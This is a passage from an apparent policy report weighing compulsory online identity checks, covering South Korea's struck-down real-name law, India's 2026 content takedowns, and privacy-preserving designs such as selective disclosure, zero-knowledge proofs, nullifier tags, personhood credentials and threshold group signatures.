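The Korean studies found some loss of lawful participation, but it was mostly brief. Cho and Kim's nickname forum averaged 388 posts a day in the three weeks after the law took effect, down from 462 in the three weeks before. The number of people who posted each day hardly changed, so people seem to have written less instead of leaving. Within six months, posts had risen far above their old level, but South Korea elected a president that December, which would have made a political forum busy under any rule.

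Occasional posters may have been more cautious. Of the 2,545 people who posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. On the real-name forum, by contrast, people were more likely to return in 2007 than in 2006. Woo, Nah and Choi found more deletions on their portal after the law, which suggests that some people reconsidered what they had written.

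These averages cannot rule out a serious chilling effect on a small group. The nickname forum received 976 posts a day in one three-week stretch of 2006 and 462 a day in the weeks before the law. If nurses, soldiers and civil servants reporting wrongdoing had written 2% of its posts and all of them had stopped, the total would have fallen by about nine posts a day. Nobody would have noticed, but the lost posts might have included most of those that mattered to the public.

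The same problem is worse for media. Sumitra's neighbour may film only one ration dealer in her life. If she decided not to post the video because the platform had her Aadhaar details, her decision would not appear in any statistic. She would also have more to fear than a Korean forum user, since the dealer could tell from the video where she had been standing.

Some users and companies avoided South Korea's identity verification law. In 2009 YouTube switched off uploads for anyone who had chosen its South Korea setting, so it did not have to verify them, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Users could still upload by choosing another country's setting. Companies would be less willing to do the same in India, a much larger market, but the makers of small AI tools based abroad could.

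### The 2011 breach

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the South Korean portal Nate and social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, user IDs, passwords, mobile numbers, email addresses and national ID numbers, according to Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011). The sites' owner, SK Communications, said that the ID numbers and passwords were encrypted and that the attack had come from computers in China.

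*South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, argues that the real-name law made the breach worse and reports that a government ministry restated its plan to abolish the requirement soon afterwards. The law is probably only part of the explanation, because large sites had collected resident numbers before 2007 and the regulator's exemption for social networks seems to have covered Cyworld. But the law required sites to keep identity details, which made it harder for any company to reduce the personal data it held.

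A country could verify accounts without repeating this mistake, for example with Aadhaar's yes-or-no check or a wallet credential that leaves out the ID number. But a platform that used e-KYC or accepted photographs of ID cards would hold identity data very attractive to thieves. Encryption also does little to stop dishonest staff like those behind some of the NADRA leaks.

### Why the court struck the law down

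On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously held that the law violated freedom of expression and people's right to control their personal data. Media Today, an online newspaper, had brought the case along with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The regulator had argued that the law kept names out of public view and applied only to people who chose to post.

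The judges accepted that the government had a legitimate aim, and that reminding people they could be identified was a suitable way to pursue it. They rejected the claim that the law was censorship, because it applied regardless of a post's content. The law failed because they thought less intrusive measures would work and the harm outweighed the benefit.

The judges noted that police could already trace many offenders through IP addresses, and that sites could remove or temporarily block harmful posts. Someone determined to hide could use another person's name and resident number, so the law would fail against the people who were hardest to trace. The judges also thought the law covered too many sites, that it relied on uncertain estimates of visitor numbers to decide which ones, and that a site might have to keep a user's details forever if nobody deleted the post.

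The judges relied on research submitted by the regulator itself and found no sign that the law had significantly reduced defamatory or insulting posts. Korean users were moving to foreign sites, and foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number could not post. The judges concluded that the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

They predicted a chilling effect, reasoning that people who do not know exactly what the law prohibits will probably keep quiet if they have to give their name and ID number. They cited no measurement of how many people had done so. The decision therefore rested less on proof that speech had suffered than on the government's failure to show enough benefit to justify the risk. An Indian court applying the Supreme Court's proportionality test might similarly ask whether the benefits of compulsory checks on social media justify the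 risk to speech.

The Korean court has rejected some identity checks and upheld others. In January 2021 it struck down the separate rule for election campaigns (*Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). It later voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A person who cannot post on a city council's board can still speak elsewhere.

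Korean politicians have also kept returning to the idea. Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* ("akple" is Korean slang for malicious comments) reports that a parliamentary subcommittee passed a bill that would have required sites to display commenters' user IDs. Civil liberties groups objected that this would indirectly bring back real-name verification. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), a law journal article, judged the original law relatively ineffective against libel. It proposed instead that portals be allowed to opt in to verification and that victims rely more on civil lawsuits.

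### India's takedowns in 2026

An identity requirement in India would affect people in a country where the authorities already remove a great deal of speech. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025 and more than in any other country except Indonesia.

Government requests cannot easily account for that total. Mishra (2026) reported in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* that departments asked social media companies to remove about 244,000 items between March and July, and that state governments made 82% of those requests. In an average month, Meta alone restricted nearly 20 times as many items as departments asked all companies to remove. The counts cover slightly different months, and Meta may have blocked many copies of the same item.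 The government's fact-checking unit has rejected claims about automated blocking by Meta.

Some of the restricted posts were plainly political:

- Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic in Tamil Nadu, posted satire about a party's position on a bill to redraw constituencies. X restricted the post within hours and told him that MeitY had asked for this.
- Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, explained in a video why women from disadvantaged castes and tribes might not benefit from a quota for women in parliament. Instagram restricted it without a clear reason and gave him no way to appeal.
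- During protests in October against the Chief Election Commissioner, users found that posts documenting the events had been restricted, according to SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), an account by a digital rights group.

The government's Press Information Bureau says most takedowns over the past two years have concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after youth protests in May was political. Both could be true because they cover different sets of removals.

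Officials often use section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a platform that ignores a notice about unlawful content can lose its safe harbour. Singh (2026) reported in *Bid to eliminate the messenger* that posts by journalists, parties and activists were disappearing this way with little explanation. Platforms have three hours to act on a notice, so they have little reason to contest the removal of a joke.

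Users have begun to win some right to an explanation. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that the rules do not require anyone to tell users about a takedown order. The October judgment in the Haryana 24 case, however, entitled them to a copy. Police had sought to block the outlet's whole page, saying that one of its directors, accused in an extortion case, had used it to intimidate the victim. Bar & Bench reported that the court also held that only police officers of at least Deputy Inspector General rank may issue takedown notices.

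In December MeitY advised platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that the advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power. If MeitY used that power against Rangaswamy's post, the advisory would not have entitled him to see the order. A senior MeitY official said in October that the ministry was not issuing takedown orders. This is hard to reconcile with Rangaswamy's notification unless the official meant only notices under section 79(3)(b).

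The courts have not yet ruled on automatic blocking. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) is challenging it in the Delhi High Court after Instagram restricted two of the site's videos about Supreme Court proceedings. On 19 November the court formally notified the other parties of the petition.

These cases show how much enforcement speech in India already faces, but not what an identity link would do. The authorities acted against posts, usually without needing to know who wrote them, and Rangaswamy was already using a verified account. Existing takedowns would also make the effect of compulsory identity checks harder to measure, because if political satire became rarer after India introduced them, takedowns could be the cause.

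An identity link would make it riskier to joke about politicians. In September an AI-made video of Kerala's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage passed 10 million views, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). The page that posted it had labelled it as AI, and Satheesan joked about how well he danced. A less good-humoured politician could already ask for the video's removal. If every account had a verified name behind it, police could also go to the maker's home the same day, and some satirists would probably decide not to make the joke.

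### What victims lack

The case for compulsory verification comes mostly from people who deal with victims of abuse and fraud. The Indian parliamentary committee on women's empowerment described stalking, sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) and the sharing of intimate pictures by people who are unlikely to be identified. It also noted that recorded cybercrimes against children grew twentyfold between 2017 and 2022, ThePrint reported. A rule that modestly restrained such abusers could be worth some loss of casual comment.

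Abuse also silences people. A woman who leaves a platform after a stranger posts fake nude images of her has been silenced, just like someone who stays quiet for fear of the police. Counting only the speech that identity checks deter would therefore be unfair to supporters of verification. But the Korean evidence gives them limited support, because the law did not clearly reduce even ordinary insults.

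Whether a verified name would help a victim depends on what is delaying her case. Meta told the committee that it answers police requests within 72 hours. Suppose police take 20 days to start on a complaint, Meta takes three days to supply a phone number, the mobile operator takes three days to supply a name, and police need 30 days to examine devices and gather evidence. A verified name on the account would save the operator's three days out of 56, while hiring enough investigators to halve the 20-day wait would save ten.

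These durations are invented, but the backlog at Pakistan's cybercrime wing and the long search for the maker of the Rashmika Mandanna video suggest that investigators' time is a real constraint. Meta reportedly left most police queries in the Mandanna case unanswered, which seems inconsistent with a 72-hour standard. Faster or fuller replies from Meta might have helped more than linking each account to a national ID.

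When an offender registers with a throwaway email address and hides his location, the platform has no name to give investigators, and adding more investigators will not change that. The committee believes that more offenders are hiding this way, but they are also the people most likely to rent or steal a verified account. The committee's figures count crimes and complaints, but do not show how many investigations failed because nobody could identify the suspect. That number would be the best single test of its proposal.

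Many victims first want the images removed, which does not require knowing who posted them. India's three-hour removal deadline helps them, but it also applies to political posts. A platform can safely remove intimate images within hours because it needs little more than confirmation from the person shown that they did not consent. Satire and news footage require a judgement about truth or law, so a longer deadline for those would reduce mistaken removals without slowing help for victims of sexual abuse.

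Fraud victims need a fast response. If a pensioner has paid a scammer after watching a fake video of the finance minister, her best chance of recovering the money is for the bank to freeze it before it moves through several rented accounts. The name of the person who posted the video may help with a prosecution months later. Verifying advertisers and payment recipients would address the fraud more directly, without requiring people who only want to post an opinion or a video to identify themselves.

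## Proving something about a poster without revealing a name

A platform often needs one fact about a user rather than a name. A dating app that bars children needs to know that each user is an adult, and a platform that has banned a harasser needs to recognise him if he opens a new account. Cryptographers have found ways to prove such facts from a government ID while hiding everything else on it.

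Suppose Sumitra's neighbour, Asha, has filmed the ration dealer cheating his customers. She is afraid of him, so she wants to post the video without her name but still show viewers that a real person from the area posted it.

### Showing one field and hiding the rest

The Aadhaar credential that people can keep in a phone wallet allows selective disclosure, or showing one signed fact while hiding the others. UIDAI's *Aadhaar SD-JWT Specifications* list more than 40 fields that a holder can show separately, including name, photograph, district and whether the person is over 18.

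If UIDAI signed the details as one document, hiding any field would break the signature. It signs hashes instead:

1. For each field, UIDAI picks a random number r, called a salt, and computes d = H(r, field name, value).
2. UIDAI signs the list of these hashes, along with a public key whose private half stays on the holder's phone.
3. To show that she is over 18, Asha sends the signed list and the salt, name and value of that one field.
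4. The site recomputes the hash, finds it on the list and checks UIDAI's signature.
5. The site can also ask the phone to sign a message with the private key, which proves that the sender has not simply copied the credential.

Without the salts, a site could guess the hidden fields. An 80-year span has only about 29,000 possible birth dates, so the site could hash them all and look for a match. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, makes the fifth step optional, but a site that skipped it would accept a stolen copy.

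The main benefit is that fewer organisations hold full ID details. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, has said that businesses collect Aadhaar numbers and keep them in "an excel sheet somewhere, which leaks", according to Mobile ID World's *UIDAI Revamps Aadhaar App and Expands Wallet Links for Verifiable Credentials*.

But hiding fields does not stop two sites from recognising the same person. Every time Asha shows her credential, the site also receives the same unique identifier, public key and signed list of hashes. If she shows a dating app only that she is over 18 and later shows a hotel her name, the two companies could compare records, match the identifier and put her name on the dating profile. UIDAI, which created the identifier, could presumably name her from the dating app's records alone.

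The credential also contains a web address where a site can check whether UIDAI has suspended or revoked it. If each credential has its own address, every check reveals to UIDAI that somebody is using that credential, and probably on which site.

The European Union's planned wallet gives each person a batch of credentials with different identifiers, so that colluding sites cannot match them. The issuer signs every credential, though, so it could still recognise one that a site sent back. UIDAI's specification doesn't mention batches.

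Batches also create a new weakness, which *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) calls credential pooling. If a site asks for an identity credential and a press card, two people could each supply one, because nothing visible ties the credentials to the same person. The EU's technical framework does not specify a way to prevent this.

In July 2026 Arattai, a messaging app made by the Indian company Zoho, introduced an optional green badge for users who verify their identity through the Aadhaar app. Arattai says it stores no Aadhaar details, according to IANS's *Zoho's Arattai introduces Aadhaar-based identity verification to curb impersonation* (2026). Users can also choose to receive messages only from verified profiles, so someone without a working Aadhaar may be unable to reach them.

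### Proving that a valid ID exists

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Asha could use one to show that she has a valid Aadhaar record without sending the record, its identifier or UIDAI's signature.

Asha's Aadhaar letter has a QR code containing her details, D, and UIDAI's signature on them, s. UIDAI's public key is two numbers, n and e. The signature is valid if dividing sᵉ by n leaves a remainder equal to the hash of D, written in a standard format. Normally a checker needs to see both D and s. With a zero-knowledge proof, Asha's phone shows only that it has some D and s that pass this test.

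PSE's *How Does It Work?* describes this method in Anon Aadhaar, an open-source project by PSE, a privacy research group in the Ethereum blockchain community. The proof works roughly like this:

1. The software rewrites the signature check as a long list of small equations. Anon Aadhaar's *Mopro vs. PolygonID Stack Feedback* gives the number as 1,041,531.
2. The phone works out hidden values that satisfy all the equations and encodes them in polynomials. The equations all hold only if two of the resulting polynomials are identical.
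3. The site checks whether the polynomials agree at a single point that the phone could not choose. Two different polynomials of degree two million can agree at no more than two million points, and there are about 10⁷⁶ to choose from, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing.
4. The phone mixes random numbers into the proof, so the check reveals nothing about D or s.

In these systems, somebody usually has to choose the secret point in advance and then destroy it, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

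Anon Aadhaar reveals nothing about the holder by default, but an app can ask for up to four fields: whether the person is over 18, their gender, their state and their postal PIN code. India has about 19,000 PIN codes, so each covers about 75,000 people on average. If Asha revealed only her PIN code, a newsroom would learn that the video came from someone with a local address, though the dealer might still guess who she was from the camera angle.

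The proof can also include a value that the user chooses, which the project calls a signal. If Asha used the hash of her video as the signal, nobody could reuse the proof for a different file. Viewers would learn that someone with a valid Aadhaar record from that PIN code had approved this video. Like a named signature, the proof would not show that the scene was real.

The Aadhaar record may not belong to the poster, because anyone with a picture of its QR code can make the proof, and people often hand over photocopies of their Aadhaar letters. The code includes the time when UIDAI generated it, so a site can require a recent one. *DIP-40*, a proposal to offer Indian citizens cheaper tickets to an Ethereum conference, relied on recent codes because only someone with access to the holder's UIDAI account should be able to get a new one.

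### Speed, and what people can use today

Early versions of Anon Aadhaar were slow, averaging about 30 seconds per proof in a web browser according to PSE's *Announcing Anon Aadhaar*. Rushi's *A Developer Experience Retrospective* reported about four seconds in a later mobile build, and Mopro's *Performance and Benchmarks* lists times from 2.4 to 19.8 seconds depending on the software. The phone also needs a 600 MB file to create the proof, which is a lot for a cheap handset.

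Much of the difficulty comes from the signatures that governments already use. ISRG, a non-profit that works on internet security, explains that these signatures are secure but work poorly with zero-knowledge proofs, and that official bodies have not approved the types that work well. Replacing every ID would take years, but Longfellow, a newer proof system, works efficiently with the existing signatures.

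Microsoft's *Vega* describes an even faster system. It proved a fact from a mobile driving licence in 92 milliseconds on an ordinary device. The proof was 108 KB and took 23 milliseconds to check. Vega needs no secret setup, and its proving file is only 464 KB. It also requires a signature from a key locked inside the phone, so a copy of the licence would not be enough.

| System | What it proves | Status |
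|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar credential in a phone wallet | Chosen fields, by selective disclosure | In use |
| Anon Aadhaar | A valid Aadhaar QR code, and up to four fields | Working open-source software |
| Self | Facts such as age or nationality from an Aadhaar QR code | In use since September 2025 |
| UIDAI's zero-knowledge proofs | Age | Under development |
| Vega | Facts from a mobile driving licence | Research system |
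| Proofs in the EU's wallet | Facts from a wallet credential | Optional in the code library, but not enabled in the reference app |

UIDAI's 2026 presentation at ID4Africa lists two methods under development for age checks: Longfellow and BBS+, the latter a type of signature designed for this purpose. The same slides show a concert where security staff check ticket holders without learning their names.

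Mithal (2026) writes in *Partnering with UIDAI to Bring A Secure, Digital-First Identity with Aadhaar* that Google has built zero-knowledge proofs into its phone wallet, which now accepts Aadhaar credentials. But Biometric Update's *Google Wallet supports Aadhaar verifiable credentials in India* describes the Aadhaar feature as selective disclosure. Unless UIDAI has switched on the newer methods, Indian users probably still send the same identifier every time.

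### Banning someone without knowing who he is

A plain zero-knowledge proof looks new each time, so a banned harasser could use his ID to open another account. To stop this, a site can require a tag that is always the same for one person on that site. Cryptographers call it a nullifier. If k is a secret belonging to the user,

T = H(k, site name).

The phone sends T with a proof that it calculated T correctly from the secret behind a valid ID. If the site bans the harasser, it adds T to a block list. When he comes back with a new email address, his phone produces the same T and the site refuses him. His tag on another site is different. Neither site learns his name, and nobody can connect the two tags without k.

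This would help a platform deal with the student's former boyfriend, who makes a fake, loses his account and opens another. It wouldn't help the police prosecute him, because a tag doesn't lead to a name or phone number.

The scheme depends on who knows k. Anon Aadhaar uses the photograph in the QR code as k, so T = H(site's code, photograph), according to PSE's *Anon Aadhaar Nullifier Overview*. UIDAI has everyone's photograph, and the site's code is not secret. If UIDAI stores the photographs exactly as they appear in the QR codes, it could work out everyone's tag for a site in about 24 minutes with a computer that calculates a million tags a second. The project's design note, *Anon Aadhaar nullifier*, acknowledges this problem.

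If the platform displayed tags beside posts and the dealer had kept a copy of Asha's Aadhaar letter, he could calculate her tag from the copy alone and check whether it matched the tag beside a post.

Biometric Update's *Self integrates Aadhaar to enable age, identity verification with ZKPs* describes an identity app called Self. The app builds its registration tag from the holder's name, date of birth and the last four digits of their Aadhaar number. zkSecurity, which audited the design in September 2025, warned that someone who knows a registered user's name could find the date of birth and digits by trying every combination, about 290 million guesses, which would take five minutes at a million a second. A match would show that the person had registered with Self, but not necessarily what they had done with it afterwards.

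Tags based on ID details can also change. The auditors noted that people can alter their names in Aadhaar fairly easily, which would give a banned user a new tag. A new photograph would do the same in Anon Aadhaar, so PSE's *Introducing Anon Aadhaar v1* introduced a second tag based on other details.

A better secret is a random number that the phone generates and UIDAI never sees. UIDAI would then have to limit each person to one registered number and have a way to replace it if they lost their phone. Replacement would have to be strict enough to stop a banned user from getting a new number by falsely reporting a lost phone, but not so strict that an honest user could lose every account.

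Another option is to keep part of the secret on independent servers. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications* describes a network in which t of N servers must cooperate to calculate a tag, so a government that knew everyone's ID details could not calculate tags alone. The author mainly worries that a government could secretly corrupt t of the servers and unmask every user. *world_id_proof*, part of the code for the identity project World ID, also calculates tags with help from a network of servers.

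Privacy regulators may object to limiting each person to one tag per site. AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, argues that a person should be able to use several pseudonyms on one site, so that the site can't track all their activity. A nurse might reasonably want one account under her own name and another for writing about her hospital. But a site that allowed this would also let a banned harasser return under a new pseudonym.

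### Personhood credentials

The best-known proposal for anonymous verification concerns bots more than ID fraud. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Its 32 authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, worried that AI would make fake accounts more convincing and much cheaper, and that platforms would respond by demanding everyone's legal identity.

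The proposal requires the issuer to give each person at most one credential, and to renew or recheck it regularly to limit theft and sale. It also requires that the holder use a different pseudonym with each service, and that nobody be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer share all their data. The tags in Anon Aadhaar don't meet the second requirement because UIDAI could recalculate them.

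Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't appear in person at an enrolment office or forge strong cryptography, so it can't obtain these credentials by itself. The argument is weaker where enrolment or recovery happens online. If the police account is right, the gang in the Ahmedabad case could have used its AI video to obtain a personhood credential in each victim's name.

A person can lend a credential to software, so the credential does not show that a human wrote a post or filmed a video. It does limit how many accounts one operator can run. For media provenance, its main use would be against campaigns that run many supposedly independent pages, since each page would need a different person's credential.

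The paper proposes having several issuers so that no single government or company could control who counts as a person. If a tax office, a university and a charity all issued credentials, someone who qualified with all three could open three accounts. Each additional issuer therefore weakens the limit on accounts per person, but makes the system harder to control and easier to join.

Two years later, most of the parts exist, but nobody seems to have combined them in a national ID. *Clear Human Web* (November 2026) reports that one-per-person tags exist in specifications but not in any released version of the EU wallet. It also notes that Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous web tokens, has no issuer that vouches for people.

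### Letting several bodies together reveal a name

With personhood credentials, nobody can identify someone who commits a serious crime. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, make identification possible. Anyone can check that some member of a group signed a file, but only a designated authority, called the opener, can find out which member.

If the group were everyone with an Aadhaar number, Asha's video could carry a signature on the video's hash, her name and ID number encrypted so that only the opener could read them, and a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity belongs to the signer. The proof would stop a forger from encrypting somebody else's name. Viewers would see that the signature is valid but not who made it.

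A single opener could unmask every anonymous speaker in the country, so designers can split its key among n bodies and require t of them to agree. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7, t = 2 and n = 3. The designer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives each body one of the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two bodies can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One body alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. For larger t, designers use a polynomial of degree t − 1, with arithmetic that ensures t − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key. The bodies can also decrypt one name together without reassembling the key.

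Suppose five bodies hold shares and three must agree. If each independently approves 20% of bad requests and 90% of proper ones, about 6% of bad requests and 99% of proper ones would succeed. These approval rates are invented, and the assumption of independence matters most. A High Court, a human rights commission and a press council might judge a request differently from one another, but five departments that answer to the same minister probably wouldn't.

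Splitting the key among several bodies would be a stronger check than India has now, because police could not get the name from the file until enough of those bodies had acted.

Opening a signature to reveal the signer's name would still not prove who made a fake. The name could belong to a victim of identity theft, and a criminal who posted without a signature would leave none to open.

### Pseudonyms in the European wallet

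The EU is trying to give pseudonyms legal backing. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, which people may choose to use. Websites may not refuse pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. India and Pakistan do not appear to have an equivalent rule.

The technology doesn't yet deliver the promised privacy. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) warns that wallet providers may be able to link people's pseudonyms over time if they can observe how those pseudonyms are used. Critics also alleged that the early technical rules would have let police trace every pseudonym to a real person.

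The deadline for the wallet is 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss it. In December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would be ready and expected a launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

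### When police have the phone or the state blocks the ID

These designs hide a person from websites better than from someone holding her unlocked phone. If police seized Asha's phone and it contained her key k, they could use the phone to calculate her tag for any site and check whether it matched the tag on an anonymous post. A secure chip stops them from copying the key, but not from using the phone as she would. A zero-knowledge proof without a tag is safer because the phone produces a different proof each time, but police might still find the original video in her photo gallery.

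The Aadhaar app also shows when and on what device an authentication took place. This helps people notice fraud, but it would give an officer holding someone's phone a partial history of where that person had used their ID.

The state can also stop someone from making new proofs. UIDAI's credential can be active, suspended or revoked, and the *ISO 18013-5 Aadhaar mDoc Specs* limit its second format to one year. Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, warn that the operators of centralised biometric systems such as Aadhaar can block individuals, which they call "personalized censorship of identities". Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they all start from a state-issued credential. If NADRA adopted them, someone like Hafiz Hamdullah, whose card it cancelled, would lose his anonymous badge as well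 as his ordinary one.

If platforms ignored ID suspensions, they would protect government critics but also let thieves keep using stolen IDs. One compromise would be for a platform to check an ID when someone joins and keep the account open if the state later withdraws the ID.

### Whether a government would accept a system it cannot open

Governments seem willing to accept anonymous proofs for age checks. UIDAI is developing such proofs, and India TV (2026) reported that Krishnan promoted the Aadhaar app as a way for platforms to check ages without receiving other personal data. Investigators lose little useful information when a website's age checks are anonymous.

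India would probably resist a badge that let people post with no traceable identity behind it, since it objected even to WhatsApp usernames, which would hide phone numbers only from other users. It would accept group signatures more easily, but officials might then press for a lower t or for bodies they control.

Supporters of anonymous proofs can rightly answer that investigators would lose little, because they could still use phone numbers, internet addresses and payments. But for the same reason, a proof adds little privacy on its own. If Asha's platform has her phone number, even a perfect zero-knowledge proof hides her only from viewers, not from the police. To hide her from both, the platform would have to accept the proof in place of a phone number.

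In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, Barnett (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that zero-knowledge proofs do not fix the problems with compulsory age checks. There is good reason to worry that privacy-preserving checks will make officials more comfortable requiring checks everywhere. A person who would refuse to upload a passport to read a forum might accept a one-second proof, and the site could later ask for her name as well.

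### People without the ID

None of these designs directly helps someone who has no ID, such as a resident of Machar Colony without a CNIC. She could be worse off, because platforms might ask for a private badge more often than a public one, as it is easier to justify.

People whose fingerprints often fail might gain a little, because they can use a credential stored on their phone for up to a year without scanning a finger each time. But they need a smartphone, and in the credential's first three months there were only about 1.5 downloads for every 100 Aadhaar numbers. Sumitra, whose record still lists her late husband's phone number, might not be able to set one up.

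Additional issuers would help most. A newspaper, a trade union or a village council could meet Sumitra in person and issue her a credential as proof that she is a real resident. But platforms would have to decide whether to trust hundreds of small issuers, and a dishonest one could issue credentials for as many imaginary residents as it liked.

| Design | Attribution | Surveillance | Speech | Exclusion |
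|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with a named certificate | Shows the signer's name to every viewer; makers of fakes won't sign | Anyone can collect the files a person has signed | Exposes witnesses to threats | Needs a working ID |
| Selective disclosure | Shows only chosen facts; UIDAI could probably name the holder | Sites can recognise a reused credential, and so can UIDAI | Hides the name from viewers, but not from sites and UIDAI if they cooperate | Needs a working ID and a smartphone |
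| Zero-knowledge proof without a tag | Shows that someone used a valid ID, but not who | The proof reveals almost nothing; phone numbers and internet addresses still do | Best for a one-time witness, if the platform asks for nothing else | The same, unless other bodies can issue credentials |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a one-per-person tag | Recognises a banned user on one site, but gives no name | Depends on the secret; with Anon Aadhaar, UIDAI or anyone with a copy of the ID can match tags | Allows lasting pseudonyms; a seized phone can expose them | The same, and a wrongly banned person can't start again |
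| Group signature with one opener | Gives a name on request, which may belong to an identity theft victim | The opener can unmask everyone | Speakers must trust one authority | Needs a working ID |
| Group signature with t of n openers | The same, but only when t bodies agree | Unmasking people in bulk requires t bodies to collude | Safer if the bodies are truly independent | Needs a working ID |
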